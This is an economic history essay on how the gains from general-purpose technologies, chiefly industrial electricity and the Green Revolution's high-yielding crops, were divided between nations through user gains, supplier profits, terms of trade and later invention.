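# How Gains from Past General-Purpose Technologies Were Distributed Between Nations

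## What a general-purpose technology is and how a country gains from one

A general-purpose technology is one that most of an economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. Steam power and electricity are the standard examples, and economists usually add computers and the internet. These technologies have raised incomes across much of the world over the past two centuries, though some countries had them generations before others. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2003) reports that nearly 70 percent of American households had electricity by 1929. In low-income countries, only about 45 percent of people had electricity in the early 2020s, according to figures in the Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution*.

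How a country fares depends only partly on when a general-purpose technology arrives. It also depends on how much its people use the technology, whether the profits stay at home or go abroad, and whether the technology raises or lowers the price of the country's exports. Electricity, the high-yielding crops of the Green Revolution, mobile phones and the internet have all spread widely enough to leave a record of these effects.

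### The definition

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1992), which the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. They say such a technology spreads to most sectors, improves over time so that its users' costs keep falling, and makes new products and processes easier to invent.

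Further invention keeps growth going. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as a contrast, because installing bulbs raises output per hour only until everyone has them. After that, the economy stays richer but grows no faster than before. Electric power in factories had a longer-lasting effect. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand close to it. With an electric motor on each machine, manufacturers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey trace Ford's assembly line to this rearrangement and to better machine tools.

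The category has no sharp boundary, because most technologies have these characteristics to some degree, as Jovanovic and Rousseau concede. The economic historian Alexander Field doubted that the category was very useful. He pointed out that the cotton gin had large effects though it had only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but hardly mattered. Bekar and colleagues answer that a general-purpose technology must also lack close substitutes, which rules out the pen.

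They also keep economic effects out of the definition. Lasers meet their criteria, even though they fitted into existing workplaces and caused no upheaval in the wider economy. This suits comparisons between countries because it leaves open whether a given country gained. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compared the use of electricity in manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century. It found no general boost to productivity, and the gains varied widely.

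### How the four cases measure up

Electricity has the best claim to being a general-purpose technology, but Petralia (2018) reports that Moser and Nicholas rejected that claim, based on patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s. *In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) replied that patents are the wrong way to study productivity. Its evidence came from Swedish industry, where electrification raised energy productivity in the branches that put electricity to several uses. The reply seems right on the main point, since a new factory layout may never appear in a patent.

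The internet also qualifies, and the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists it alongside steam engines and electricity. Mobile phones are a less obvious case because early handsets only carried conversations. But Bekar and colleagues accept technologies with a single broad use, such as the railway, if most of the economy uses them and they lead to other inventions. Phones meet that wider definition, especially since they became pocket computers with internet access.

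The Green Revolution does not qualify as a general-purpose technology because it belongs to one sector, farming. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) describes it as the application of modern crop breeding to the agricultural problems of the developing world. The seeds kept improving, as rice breeders first raised yields, then added resistance to pests and disease, then tolerance of drought, salt and flooding. The Green Revolution is still useful for comparison because its makers built it for poor countries, whereas electricity, phones and the internet began with customers in rich ones. Foundations and aid agencies paid for the research, at centres such as the International Rice Research Institute, founded in the Philippines in 1960. The breeders worked on problems that many farmers shared and did not look for the most profitable markets.

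### Arrival, use and the size of a gap

An adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how heavily the country uses the technology after that, relative to a reference group and adjusted for income, because richer countries use more of nearly everything.

A general-purpose technology can arrive long before it is widely used. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the American electrical era from 1894, when electricity supplied about one percent of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. It took another 35 years to reach 70 percent of households. Steam was slower. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, cites Nicholas Crafts's finding that its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it made up such a small part of the economy. The length of a lag also depends on the start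 date chosen, and Bekar and colleagues stress that a general-purpose technology is a growing body of knowledge with no single start date. Counting from the practical dynamo of 1867 instead of from 1894 would add 27 years to every country's lag in electricity.

Comparisons of use need similar care, because a gap can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two can move in opposite directions. According to Center for Global Development figures, 20.0 percent of people in low-income countries had used the internet in the previous three months, against 90.2 percent in high-income countries. That is a gap of about 70 percentage points, or a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Suppose use of a technology rises from 1 to 4 percent in a poor country and from 20 to 50 percent in a rich one. The ratio falls from 20 to 12.5, but the gap grows from 19 to 46 percentage points.

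Much of the early argument about the "digital divide" was about whether to measure the gap in relative or absolute terms. Fink and Kenny (2003), in *W(h)ither the digital divide?*, found that networks were growing faster in developing countries than in developed ones, but accepted that the absolute differences were "large and widening" (quoted by The Communication Initiative). James, in *From the relative to the absolute divide in developing countries*, argues that the absolute gap matters more for welfare. He has a point about households still without a phone, since a high national growth rate doesn't help them.

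Incomes raise the same problem. Convergence means that poorer countries grow faster than richer ones, so the income gap, normally measured as a ratio, narrows. Divergence is the opposite. If a poor country's income per person rises from $1,000 to $1,100 and a rich country's from $50,000 to $52,000, the two have converged, because the poor country grew by 10 percent and the rich one by 4. But the rich country gained twenty times as many dollars, and the difference between their incomes widened by $1,900. Interest.co.nz reports that China's income per person rose from 29.2 to 33.5 percent of the American level between 2021 and 2026, which is convergence in the ratio.

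Over the long run, incomes in rich and poor countries have diverged. The Center for Global Development credits Lant Pritchett's "Divergence, Big Time" (1997) with establishing that today's rich countries had pulled away from the poor ones. However, *Converging to Convergence* documents a trend towards convergence since 1990 and actual convergence since 2000, partly because growth sped up in poorer countries and partly because it slowed in the richest. Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, cautions that incomes can also converge because some countries are falling back. A narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence that a technology has helped poor countries, and finding out whether it has requires tracking gains and losses country by country.

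### Four channels of gain and loss

**User gains** are the benefits people and firms get from using a technology, minus what they pay for it. A country can have these gains without inventing or manufacturing the technology.

**Supplier profits** are what those who invent, own or sell the technology earn beyond what they needed to bring it to market. If the suppliers are foreign, this money leaves the country. The Green Revolution produced little of this profit because public institutions released the seeds into the public domain, and farmers could replant seed from their harvests and share it with neighbours.

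**Terms of trade** are the price of what a country exports relative to the price of what it imports. This channel affects even countries that never adopt the technology. In Evenson's account of crops, when some farmers get better seed, supply rises and the world price falls. Farmers without the seed lose because they receive a lower price while their costs stay the same. Evenson and Gollin found in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000* that even adopters gained only where their costs fell by more than prices did. Consumers benefit wherever the improvement takes place, so a country that imported its grain could gain without planting the new seed. In Evenson's simulations, crop prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66 percent higher had developing countries had no crop improvement after 1965.

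Whole countries can lose this way. *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists Supporting Globalization* (Samuelson, 2004) gives an example with two goods and two countries, labelled the United States and China. With free trade, the United States makes only good 1 and has an income per person of 1.0, while China makes only good 2 and has an income per person of 0.1.

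If Chinese workers become four times as productive in good 2, which China exports, the price of good 2 relative to good 1 falls to a quarter of its old level. Income doubles in both countries, to 2.0 in the United States and 0.2 in China. Now suppose Chinese workers instead become more productive in good 1, which the United States exports, by enough to give both countries the same relative costs. Chinese income still rises to 0.2, but the countries no longer have any reason to trade, and American income falls by half, from 1.0 to 0.5.

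Samuelson called the example overdramatic. Cheng and Zhang (2017) extended it to three goods in *Can productivity progress in China hurt the US?* They agreed that such a loss is possible but found it less permanent than he had implied.

Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, showed that a country's own progress can reduce its real income if the extra output pushes down its export prices far enough. This can happen only if foreigners give up fewer of their own goods in total when the exports become cheaper, or if growth reduces the country's own production of the goods it imports. Even under these strict conditions, the loss is not certain. The risk seems greatest for a country that supplies much of the world's output of one crop or mineral.

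**Later invention** is what a country's own engineers, firms and scientists build with the technology. It usually takes the longest to arrive. In the Green Revolution, national breeding programmes used the international centres' plants as parents for their own varieties, and Evenson reports an estimate that the centres made those programmes 30 percent more productive. Asia and Latin America had stronger national programmes than sub-Saharan Africa, so they were better able to use these plants.

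### A worked example

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, each have a national income of $100 billion a year. Both import the same new machinery in the same year, and neither makes any of it.

Country A has reliable power and trained technicians, so its firms use the machines heavily. It exports $20 billion of copper a year. The machines contain copper, so its price rises by 10 percent. Country B has frequent power cuts and gets less out of the machines. It exports $30 billion of cloth a year. Factories elsewhere can now weave cloth more cheaply, so its price falls by 20 percent. For simplicity, both countries export the same quantities as before.

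| $ billion a year | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit from use, before paying suppliers | 12 | 5 |
| Payments to foreign suppliers | −4 | −3 |
| User gains | 8 | 2 |
| Effect of changed export prices | +2 | −6 |
| Net gain or loss | +10 | −4 |

A and B began with equal incomes and had the same adoption lag, but A ends with an income of $110 billion and B with $96 billion.

B was still right to buy the machines. Factories abroad drove down the price of cloth, and without the machines B would have lost $6 billion instead of $4 billion. A survey of B's firms would accurately show that they were satisfied with the machines, but it would miss the damage to the country's export earnings.

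The world as a whole gains. If the machines cost $3 billion to supply, the suppliers keep $4 billion of the $7 billion they receive. Foreign buyers of cloth save $6 billion, and foreign buyers of copper pay $2 billion more. Adding these to the results for A and B gives a world gain of $14 billion a year. That is more than enough to compensate B for its loss, but B would not receive this compensation through the market.

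B's position may also change with time. Suppose that after ten years its engineers adapt the machines to its own cloth mills, saving $5 billion a year, and the price of cloth falls no further. B then gains $1 billion a year instead of losing $4 billion. For electricity, high-yielding crops, mobile phones and the internet, the question is therefore who received each part of the gain, and when.

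## Electricity in industry, 1880 to 1950: leaders, followers and colonies

American factories began using electric power in the late nineteenth century, but their productivity rose little until the 1920s. Some later adopters moved faster. By 1920, Norway ran most of its manufacturing on electricity, using foreign machinery and a good deal of foreign money. Foreign companies also supplied electricity in Latin America and in many colonies, where people used far less of it.

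### The delay in American factories

New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), written when economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for productivity.

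Owners of steam-powered factories had stacked the work on several floors around the central engine, and the drive belts all ran at the same speed. Factories that first adopted electric motors under a system called group drive kept their belts and old layout. Each motor turned one section of shafting, which drove a group of machines.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give two main reasons why this lasted so long. Most of the old factories still worked, so replacing them didn't pay. Electricity from outside suppliers was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when regional utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms. By then the utilities had larger power stations and longer transmission lines, and state regulation had largely freed them from the control of individual towns.

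In the 1920s firms invested heavily in new factories and could design them for unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine. Unit drive saved fuel, but the freedom to rearrange the machines mattered more. Without heavy shafting overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building. Materials moved through it faster, so the same equipment produced more in a day. A firm could also alter one department without shutting down the others.

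Electricity supplied just over 50 percent of the power used in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Over the same decade, total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, rose by about 76 percent in manufacturing, compared with 22 percent in the whole private economy. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups.

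It is harder to say how much of this surge was due to electricity. David and Wright found that the industries that electrified most also tended to get more output from their capital, and that this link strengthened during the 1920s. But American firms had another reason to reorganise. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective and kept workers longer. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrification and these changes in the labour market.

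### Britain and Germany

British factories electrified later than American ones, and in a different labour market. Before 1914, many small local companies supplied Britain's electricity. Parliament set up the Central Electricity Board in 1926, and most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933. By the end of the 1930s, British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. According to David and Wright, Britain caught up so quickly because, as a follower, it could adopt a working system without repeating the pioneers' mistakes.

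Their figures for total factor productivity in manufacturing show how much less Britain gained:

| Country | Period | Growth (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1909 | 0.7 |
| United States | 1919–1929 | 5.3 |
| United States | 1929–1937 | 2.0 |
| Britain | 1873–1913 | 0.6 |
| Britain | 1924–1937 | 1.9 |

British growth tripled, and the amount of capital needed for each unit of output fell in every manufacturing group. This looks like the American pattern on a smaller scale. David and Wright's comparison of British growth in the 1930s with American growth in the 1920s is a little unfair to Britain, though. British productivity grew faster after 1929 than before, so its growth rate for 1929 to 1937 must have been at least close to the American rate for the same years. But Britain had no earlier period of growth comparable to the American 1920s.

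Part of their explanation is schooling. American high schools had expanded in the decades before 1920, and employers valued the graduates because they could read, do sums and pick up new routines on the factory floor. Few of the graduates' jobs required specific technical knowledge learned at school. In Britain, apprenticeships were in decline, and the country did not replace them with new technical schooling.

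The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about Germany in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that spreading a general-purpose technology widely through the economy matters more than leading in new industries. The usual account of Germany's rise in the late nineteenth century stresses such a lead, above all in chemicals. Germany had outstanding scientists and inventors, but the United States was better at training large numbers of ordinary engineers and applying known methods across many industries. Ding calls the schools and training programmes that make this possible "skill infrastructure".

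Ding's German case is only partly about electricity. The review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an American productivity burst in the late nineteenth century from machine tools and standardised manufacturing. That was a generation before unit drive became common. His argument may explain how the United States took the lead, but the extra growth of the 1920s needs a separate explanation.

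Two of the reviewers, Wei and Solingen, raise the main objection, which is that Ding does not say in advance which kinds of schools and training work. If the only sign of good skill infrastructure is that a technology spread, the theory can't be proved wrong. Ding accepts that he does not specify the institutions, but replies that their form changed from one industrial revolution to the next, from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes to degrees in computer science, while their function of widening engineering knowledge stayed the same.

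This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because it gives no way to recognise a good system before seeing its results. A fairer test would count each country's trained engineers before its productivity rose. David and Wright's evidence on high schools gives Ding some support, though it concerns shop-floor workers rather than engineers.

Wei and Solingen also think he pays too little attention to the international setting, including countries' dependence on foreign technology. This may not matter much for a comparison of the United States with Germany, but it matters a great deal for countries that relied on foreigners to build and run their power stations.

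### Norway's waterfalls

Norway industrialised late by western European standards, and it lacked the engineers and banks to turn its waterfalls into electric power. The technology and much of the money came from abroad. In 1909 foreigners owned 47 percent of the capital in electricity production and 85 percent in chemicals.

Norwegian manufacturing then electrified very quickly. *Who Benefited from Industrialization?* (Leknes and Modalsli 2020) cites estimates that electricity supplied 5.8 percent of the energy used in manufacturing in 1905, 44.6 percent in 1910 and 79.8 percent in 1920. American manufacturing did not reach that level until 1929. The two countries' figures may not measure quite the same thing, but Norway seems to have reached it first. It probably helped that much of Norwegian industry was new and had fewer steam-powered factories to replace.

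Leknes and Modalsli studied how hydropower changed work in the places that got it. Comparing places with and without power stations could have been misleading, because investors might have picked areas that were already growing. Early transmission lines were short, so factories had to be near the power station, and a good site needed a steep river with plenty of water. The study therefore used the length, slope and flow of each municipality's rivers to calculate its hydropower potential and predict where the stations would be.

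This method works only if the rivers affected jobs through hydropower alone. As a check, Leknes and Modalsli looked at the 1890s, when few rural municipalities had a power station, and found that places with high hydropower potential were not industrialising faster than the rest.

The study followed 455 rural municipalities through the censuses of 1891, 1900, 1910 and 1920. Where a power station opened, manufacturing's share of employment rose by about 2.7 percentage points more than elsewhere, a large change given that the average share in 1891 was 8 percent. The estimate based on rivers' hydropower potential is larger, at 4.35 points, but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. A simpler comparison shows more manufacturing in each decade in municipalities with greater hydropower potential, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

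Leknes and Modalsli also traced individual men from the 1900 census to the 1910 census. Unskilled manual workers were 5 percentage points more likely to move up to skilled or white-collar work if their municipality got hydropower. The difference was 11 points for the sons of unskilled workers. Men in skilled manual jobs earned about 80 percent more on average than unskilled men. Norwegian workers had little formal training, but most could read and write. Leknes and Modalsli suggest that they learned the new skills on the job.

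The study measures jobs, so it can't show how much profit the foreign owners took out of the country. But Norway gained more than wages. Two Norwegians, Kristian Birkeland and Sam Eyde, invented an electrical process for making nitrates, which are used in fertiliser and explosives. Norsk Hydro built what was then Europe's largest power station of its kind for this industry. Norway exported 70,900 tons of saltpetre, a nitrate, in 1913 and 117,000 tons in 1920.

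The Norwegian government also changed the terms for investors. Around 1905 the public began to object that foreigners were buying the best waterfalls. Laws passed in 1917 restricted private and foreign ownership and required owners to hand their waterfalls over to the state after 60 to 80 years, which still gave investors decades to earn a return.

Japan also caught up quickly, at least in its use of electricity. David and Wright cite research by Ryoshin Minami showing that Japan's age of steam was much shorter than America's or Britain's because its factories turned to electricity early. From the mid-1920s, electric power spread through Japanese industries at much the same pace as through American ones. But Britain's record shows that using as much electricity as the United States did not guarantee the same productivity gain.

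### Foreign-owned utilities in Latin America and the colonies

Power companies need a lot of capital before they have any customers, so they can't raise it from their own earnings. Hausman, Neufeld and Schreiber write in *Bilateral and Multilateral Aid as a Source of Capital* (2008) that local investors in developing countries and colonies could not supply enough capital even for the largest cities. Foreign companies supplied the rest. Hausman, Hertner and Wilkins conclude in *Global Electrification* (2008), a history of the industry, that multinationals were crucial to the spread of electricity from the 1870s until about 1930.

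The owners came from a small group of rich countries. Nelles, in *Financing the Development of Foreign-Owned Electrical Systems in the Americas, 1890-1929*, lists Germany, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Britain, France, Canada and the United States. Many of the firms were "free-standing companies", which raised money in one country to run a business in another. European industrial banks, Canadian financial syndicates and American holding companies financed them in different ways. American & Foreign Power, one of the holding companies, operated in eleven Latin American countries, of which Brazil and Cuba became its most important markets and sources of revenue.

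Latin America began to electrify only a little later than Europe and the United States, but the gap in use was larger. *Electric Power*, a newspaper report from 1930, put American output in 1929 at 125 billion kilowatt-hours, out of about 300 billion for the world. Mexico produced 1.4 billion and Brazil 1.2 billion, together less than 1 percent of the world total.

The companies built mainly in cities, where many paying customers lived close together. Most rural households in poor countries did not get electricity until much later. Mines and export plantations would also have been attractive customers, because they used a lot of power in one place and earned foreign currency. For colonial Asia and Africa, however, this is an inference from how the companies made money. Records of who owned a utility do not show how its power was divided between mines and towns.

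The ownership figures also have weaknesses. *Global Electrification* (Hausman, Hertner and Wilkins, 2008) includes a table of foreign ownership by country in four periods, and the notes in Appendix B mark several entries as an "educated guess". The rise and fall of foreign ownership is clear enough, but the percentage for any one country may be far off.

There is even less evidence on prices and profits. Dividends went to shareholders abroad, and customers often thought they were paying too much. *CAPITAL*, an article on the electrical industry, reports that high electricity rates angered consumers in Mexico. It puts total foreign investment in 1940 at $449 million, of which $141 million was in electric power.

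High electricity rates do not prove that the owners made supplier profits, because they had to pay for expensive equipment and faced political risks. In the 1930s governments intervened in electricity prices, and companies had trouble converting their earnings and sending them home. Even so, Schröter and Segreto found in *Global Electrification in Depression and War, 1930-1945* that investors sold only a small part of their holdings. They may have kept the rest because the business was still profitable or because nobody would offer them a decent price.

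Norway's experience suggests that foreign ownership did not by itself prevent a country from industrialising. Norway had a literate workforce, export industries that needed a lot of power, and a government strong enough to limit what foreigners could own, but one country's history can't show which of these mattered most.

### What nationalisation changed

The Depression and the Second World War cut off much of the foreign money. By the late 1940s most people regarded electricity as a necessity, and politicians were wary of leaving it in foreign hands. Local investors and governments bought out some of the foreign-owned companies, and governments confiscated others. *American & Foreign Power in Argentina and Brazil (1926-65)* (Lanciotti and Saes, 2014) dates that company's withdrawal from the two countries to 1959–65. By the mid-1970s foreign ownership had almost disappeared from the industry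 worldwide, a change that *The Invention and Spread of Electric Utilities* (Hausman, Neufeld and Wilkins) calls "domestication".

Mexico took over its electricity industry in stages. Under President Lázaro Cárdenas, who governed from 1934 to 1940, it set up a federal electricity commission with powers to regulate the private companies and eventually to take them over. The state paid for the commission's power stations, but the commission sold 75 percent of its electricity to the foreign utilities, which still controlled distribution to customers. This arrangement lasted until the takeover in 1960.

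Nationalisation kept any future profits at home, but the industry needed as much capital as before, so governments turned to foreign aid and development banks. In March 1948 the World Bank made its first development loans for electricity, a total of $16 million to two state-owned utilities in Chile. Between 1949 and 1982 it committed $17.8 billion to 413 power projects in 86 countries. Asia received 39 percent of this, Latin America 37 percent, and Africa and all other regions together less than a quarter.

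The poorest countries were at a disadvantage because the bank at first preferred middle-income borrowers, who were more likely to repay. It began making subsidised loans to very poor countries, mainly in Africa and South Asia, only after 1960.

These loans also shifted the risk of a failed project from foreign companies' shareholders to the borrowing country's taxpayers, because the World Bank's main lending arm required a guarantee from the country's government. Money still flowed abroad, but as interest and repayments instead of dividends. By the 1980s, electricity accounted for up to a third of public investment in developing countries and a significant part of their public debt.

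It is hard to tell whether state-owned utilities charged less or served more people than the foreign companies would have. That would require comparing countries that nationalised with similar countries that did not, and nearly every country had ended foreign ownership by the mid-1970s.

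## The Green Revolution, 1960 to today: crop research aimed at poor countries

Improved seed, unlike a power station, is cheap to copy once breeders have developed it. In the late 1960s, farmers in parts of Asia and Latin America adopted new varieties of wheat and rice within a few seasons. Breeders had designed these high-yielding varieties to produce more grain per hectare, usually with fertiliser and controlled water. Harvests and incomes rose across much of the developing world, but sub-Saharan Africa gained little until much later. Economists disagree about whether the countries that fell behind simply missed out on the gains or ended up poorer.

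### Why shorter plants gave more grain

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. If farmers give them a lot of fertiliser, the heads grow heavy and the plants topple over. Semi-dwarf varieties have short, stiff stems that hold up a heavier head. As Gollin and colleagues explain, these plants also put more of their energy into grain and less into stalks and leaves.

The new seed was therefore most profitable with plenty of fertiliser, and the farmers who adopted it fastest were mostly those with irrigation. Economists call fertiliser and irrigation complementary inputs, meaning other things a technology needs to be profitable. According to figures from FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, replacing traditional varieties with modern ones raised yields by about 45 percent for wheat, 47 percent for rice and 50 percent for maize, but only 25 percent for beans.

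Evenson and Gollin (2001) note in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* that breeders also developed rice that ripens sooner. A quick-ripening variety may yield less rice per harvest, but it can leave time to grow wheat on the same field in the same year, so the yield of a single crop does not measure the full benefit.

Breeding rice and wheat was slow. Their flowers fertilise themselves, so a breeder in the 1960s had to remove the male parts with tweezers before adding pollen from another plant. The offspring of a cross vary widely, and breeders had to select over five or six generations to get plants uniform enough for farmers. Around 1960 India's national rice programme made no more than a few dozen crosses a year, while the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines averaged more than 2,500 in its early years.

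### Free seed from public centres

The wheat came from Mexico, where the Rockefeller Foundation had set up a breeding programme in 1943 under the plant scientist Norman Borlaug. Borlaug took semi-dwarf seed to India in 1963, and India and Pakistan released their first varieties in 1965. By 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares of the new wheat, and by 1977–78 it covered about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land. The rice institute released IR8, its first widely grown variety, in 1966.

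The Mexican programme grew into an international centre for maize and wheat, known as CIMMYT, and donors founded two more centres in Nigeria and Colombia in 1967. In 1971 the donors formed the Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research, now called CGIAR, to fund the network. Some proposals for sharing AI now take CGIAR as a model. The donors had mixed motives. Many people in rich countries felt an obligation to newly independent ones, but governments also feared rural revolutions during the Cold War. Gollin and colleagues think US support for rice research was connected to the country's growing involvement in war in Indochina.

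The centres sent national breeders free finished varieties and "nurseries", collections of promising experimental plants to test and cross with local ones. Evenson and Gollin counted more than 8,000 modern varieties of 11 food crops released between 1965 and 1998, from over 400 breeding programmes in more than 100 countries. The centres had made the original cross for 36 percent of them. Another 22 percent came from national programmes but had at least one ancestor from a centre. Private firms produced less than 5 percent.

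The centres made this large contribution with a small staff, employing roughly 3 percent of the maize researchers and 4 percent of the wheat researchers working in developing countries. Evenson and Gollin estimate that without the centres, national programmes would have achieved 50 to 60 percent of the Green Revolution. That estimate depends on a guess that national breeders would have produced 25 to 50 percent more varieties than they did. Evenson and Gollin also found that the centres' plants encouraged governments to spend more on breeding, so without the centres national breeders might have done less.

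### What a ten-year delay would have cost

Countries that adopted the new seed quickly may also have had better roads, schools or governments, so a simple comparison of fast and slow adopters would credit the seed with the effects of those advantages. Gollin and colleagues avoided this problem by using the dates when the centres first released a variety of each crop. The first releases were wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley and dry beans in 1979, millet in 1982, sorghum in 1983, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990.

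No country except Mexico, which had the new wheat early, could affect these dates much. They depended largely on how much scientists already knew about each crop. Researchers in rich countries had worked on wheat, rice and maize for decades, while those who took on cassava or millet had far less to build on.

Gollin and colleagues collected data on crop yields in 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010. They compared 16 crops that the centres had improved with one another and with nine minor crops, such as quinoa, buckwheat and taro, that breeders had largely ignored. They compared crops within the same country and year, so a drought or a new supply of tractors that affected all crops equally would not distort the result.

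Before the first release, yields of the improved crops and the others followed the same trend. Ten years after it, yields of the improved crops had risen 9 percent relative to the others, and after 40 years they had risen 75 percent. The gap grew because more farmers adopted the seed and breeders kept improving it. New varieties added about 1.3 percentage points to annual yield growth in cereals, 0.9 in roots and tubers, and 0.7 in beans and other pulses.

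The next step was to estimate how much each country stood to gain from the crops it already grew. For each country, Gollin and colleagues calculated

G = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

where s is a crop's share of the value of food-crop output in 1961–64, and a is its yield with new varieties divided by its yield without them. Suppose new varieties raise wheat yields by 60 percent and cassava yields by 20 percent. A country whose output was three-quarters wheat and one-quarter cassava has a G of 1.5, or a 50 percent gain. If the shares are reversed, the gain is 30 percent. The actual average across countries was 44 percent by 2010, before counting any benefit from farmers switching land to the improved crops.

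Gollin and colleagues then compared G with income per person, giving G more weight in countries where more people farmed. Their estimate implies that in a country with half its workers in agriculture, a 10 percent gain in yields raised income per person by about 14 percent, more than the extra grain alone could explain. They found that workers moved from farms to more productive jobs and that families had fewer children, which left more working-age adults for each dependant. This change in age structure accounts for about a fifth of the effect on income.

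On these estimates, a ten-year delay to the Green Revolution would have reduced income per person in the developing world in 2010 by 17 percent, or $1,273. There would also have been 223 million more people. The total loss of output up to 2010 would have been $83 trillion, about a year of world output.

| Group of countries | Income per person, 2010 ($) | Loss from a ten-year delay (%) | Loss with no Green Revolution (%) |
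|---|---|---|---|
| All in the sample | 7,580 | 17 | 51 |
| Today's least developed countries | 2,051 | 19 | 55 |
| Third with the smallest predicted effect | 6,618 | 10 | 31 |
| Third with the largest predicted effect | 5,295 | 19 | 58 |
| Poorest third in 1964 | 6,076 | 18 | 53 |
| Richest third in 1964 | 13,881 | 14 | 47 |

Gollin and colleagues themselves put little weight on the last column. By 2010 every country in the sample had some new varieties, so the data offer no comparison without them. National or commercial breeders would probably have made the same advances eventually. The ten-year delay is more plausible, but that estimate also has a wide margin of error. The estimate leaves out the effects of world prices and trade, the health benefits of more food, and any environmental damage.

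There are two further reasons for caution. Countries that produced a lot of wheat, rice and maize had not been growing significantly faster than others before 1965, which supports the method, but doesn't rule out some later advantage that rice-growing countries happened to share, such as the export industries that made South Korea rich. The method also assumes the same yield gain for each crop everywhere, so an African country that grew maize is assigned the developing-world average for maize even if few of its farmers had the new seed. The table therefore probably makes the gains look more even than they were.

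In a 2018 version of the study, Gollin and colleagues used soil and climate data to measure how suitable each country was for each of ten crops, and combined this with the timing of the new varieties. In 84 countries, a rise of 10 percentage points in the share of land under high-yielding varieties increased income per person by 10 to 15 percent. Farmers can't choose their climate, so this earlier version is less exposed to the objection that a country's mix of crops reflects earlier policy. Both versions found large gains, which gives more confidence in the result.

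The exact size of the gains is still in doubt. *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research* (Alston, Pardey and Rao, 2020) estimates that CGIAR spent about $60 billion over five decades and returned benefits worth ten times as much. That would be around $600 billion, less than a hundredth of the $83 trillion estimated by Gollin and colleagues. Alston and colleagues concentrate on the value of higher crop yields, while Gollin and colleagues include growth in the rest of the economy. Both estimates imply that the research was an excellent investment. But most of the larger figure comes from growth outside farming, where the effect of the seed is hardest to separate from other causes.

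### Adoption by region and the price of food

FAO figures show how unevenly the new varieties spread. They give the percentage of land that farmers planted with modern varieties, for all the crops studied in each region:

| Region | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia, including China | 13 | 43 | 63 | 82 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 4 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Latin America | 8 | 23 | 39 | 52 |
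| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1 | 4 | 13 | 27 |

Sub-Saharan Africa had reached only Asia's 1970 level by 1990, and in 1998 it was still below Asia's 1980 level.

The new varieties also kept food cheaper than it would otherwise have been. Evenson and Gollin found that without the new varieties, farmers in rich countries would have grown and exported more, which would have limited the rise in prices. Poor countries could have bought only as much of this grain as they could afford.

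Evenson and Gollin estimate that without the Green Revolution, the share of young children who were malnourished would have been 6 to 8 percentage points higher in developing countries, and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia. They estimate that 32 to 42 million children benefited.

Hazell (2003) reports that poverty in Asia fell during the Green Revolution, from almost three in five people in 1975 to fewer than one in three in 1995. In India, the share of rural people below the poverty line fluctuated between 50 and 65 percent before the mid-1960s, then fell to about a third by 1993. Hazell cites research attributing much of India's drop in poverty to agricultural growth and lower food prices.

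Lower prices hurt grain farmers who did not have the new seed. Mantell (2003) reported Evenson and Gollin's finding that these farmers did particularly badly in less favourable regions, such as sub-Saharan Africa. A poor household that bought more grain than it sold would still have gained, so the effect on a village depended on how many of its people were net sellers.

### Why sub-Saharan Africa gained later and less

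Sub-Saharan Africa relied more than Asia did on cassava, sorghum, millet and other crops that breeders improved late, and they improved sorghum and millet only modestly. This crop mix explains part of the delay, but Africa also lagged in the crops it shared with Asia. According to FAO, modern varieties covered 70 percent of Asia's sorghum land in 1998 and 26 percent of sub-Saharan Africa's. The figures were 78 and 14 percent for millet, and 70 and 17 percent for maize.

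The larger problem was that a variety bred for one place often does badly in another. Evenson and Gollin cite a classic study of hybrid maize in the United States by the economist Zvi Griliches. Farmers in Alabama got hybrid maize about 20 years after farmers in Iowa. Griliches showed that the delay arose because Iowa's hybrids were no use to Alabama's farmers, not because those farmers were backward or badly informed. They had to wait until breeders in Alabama developed suitable hybrids.

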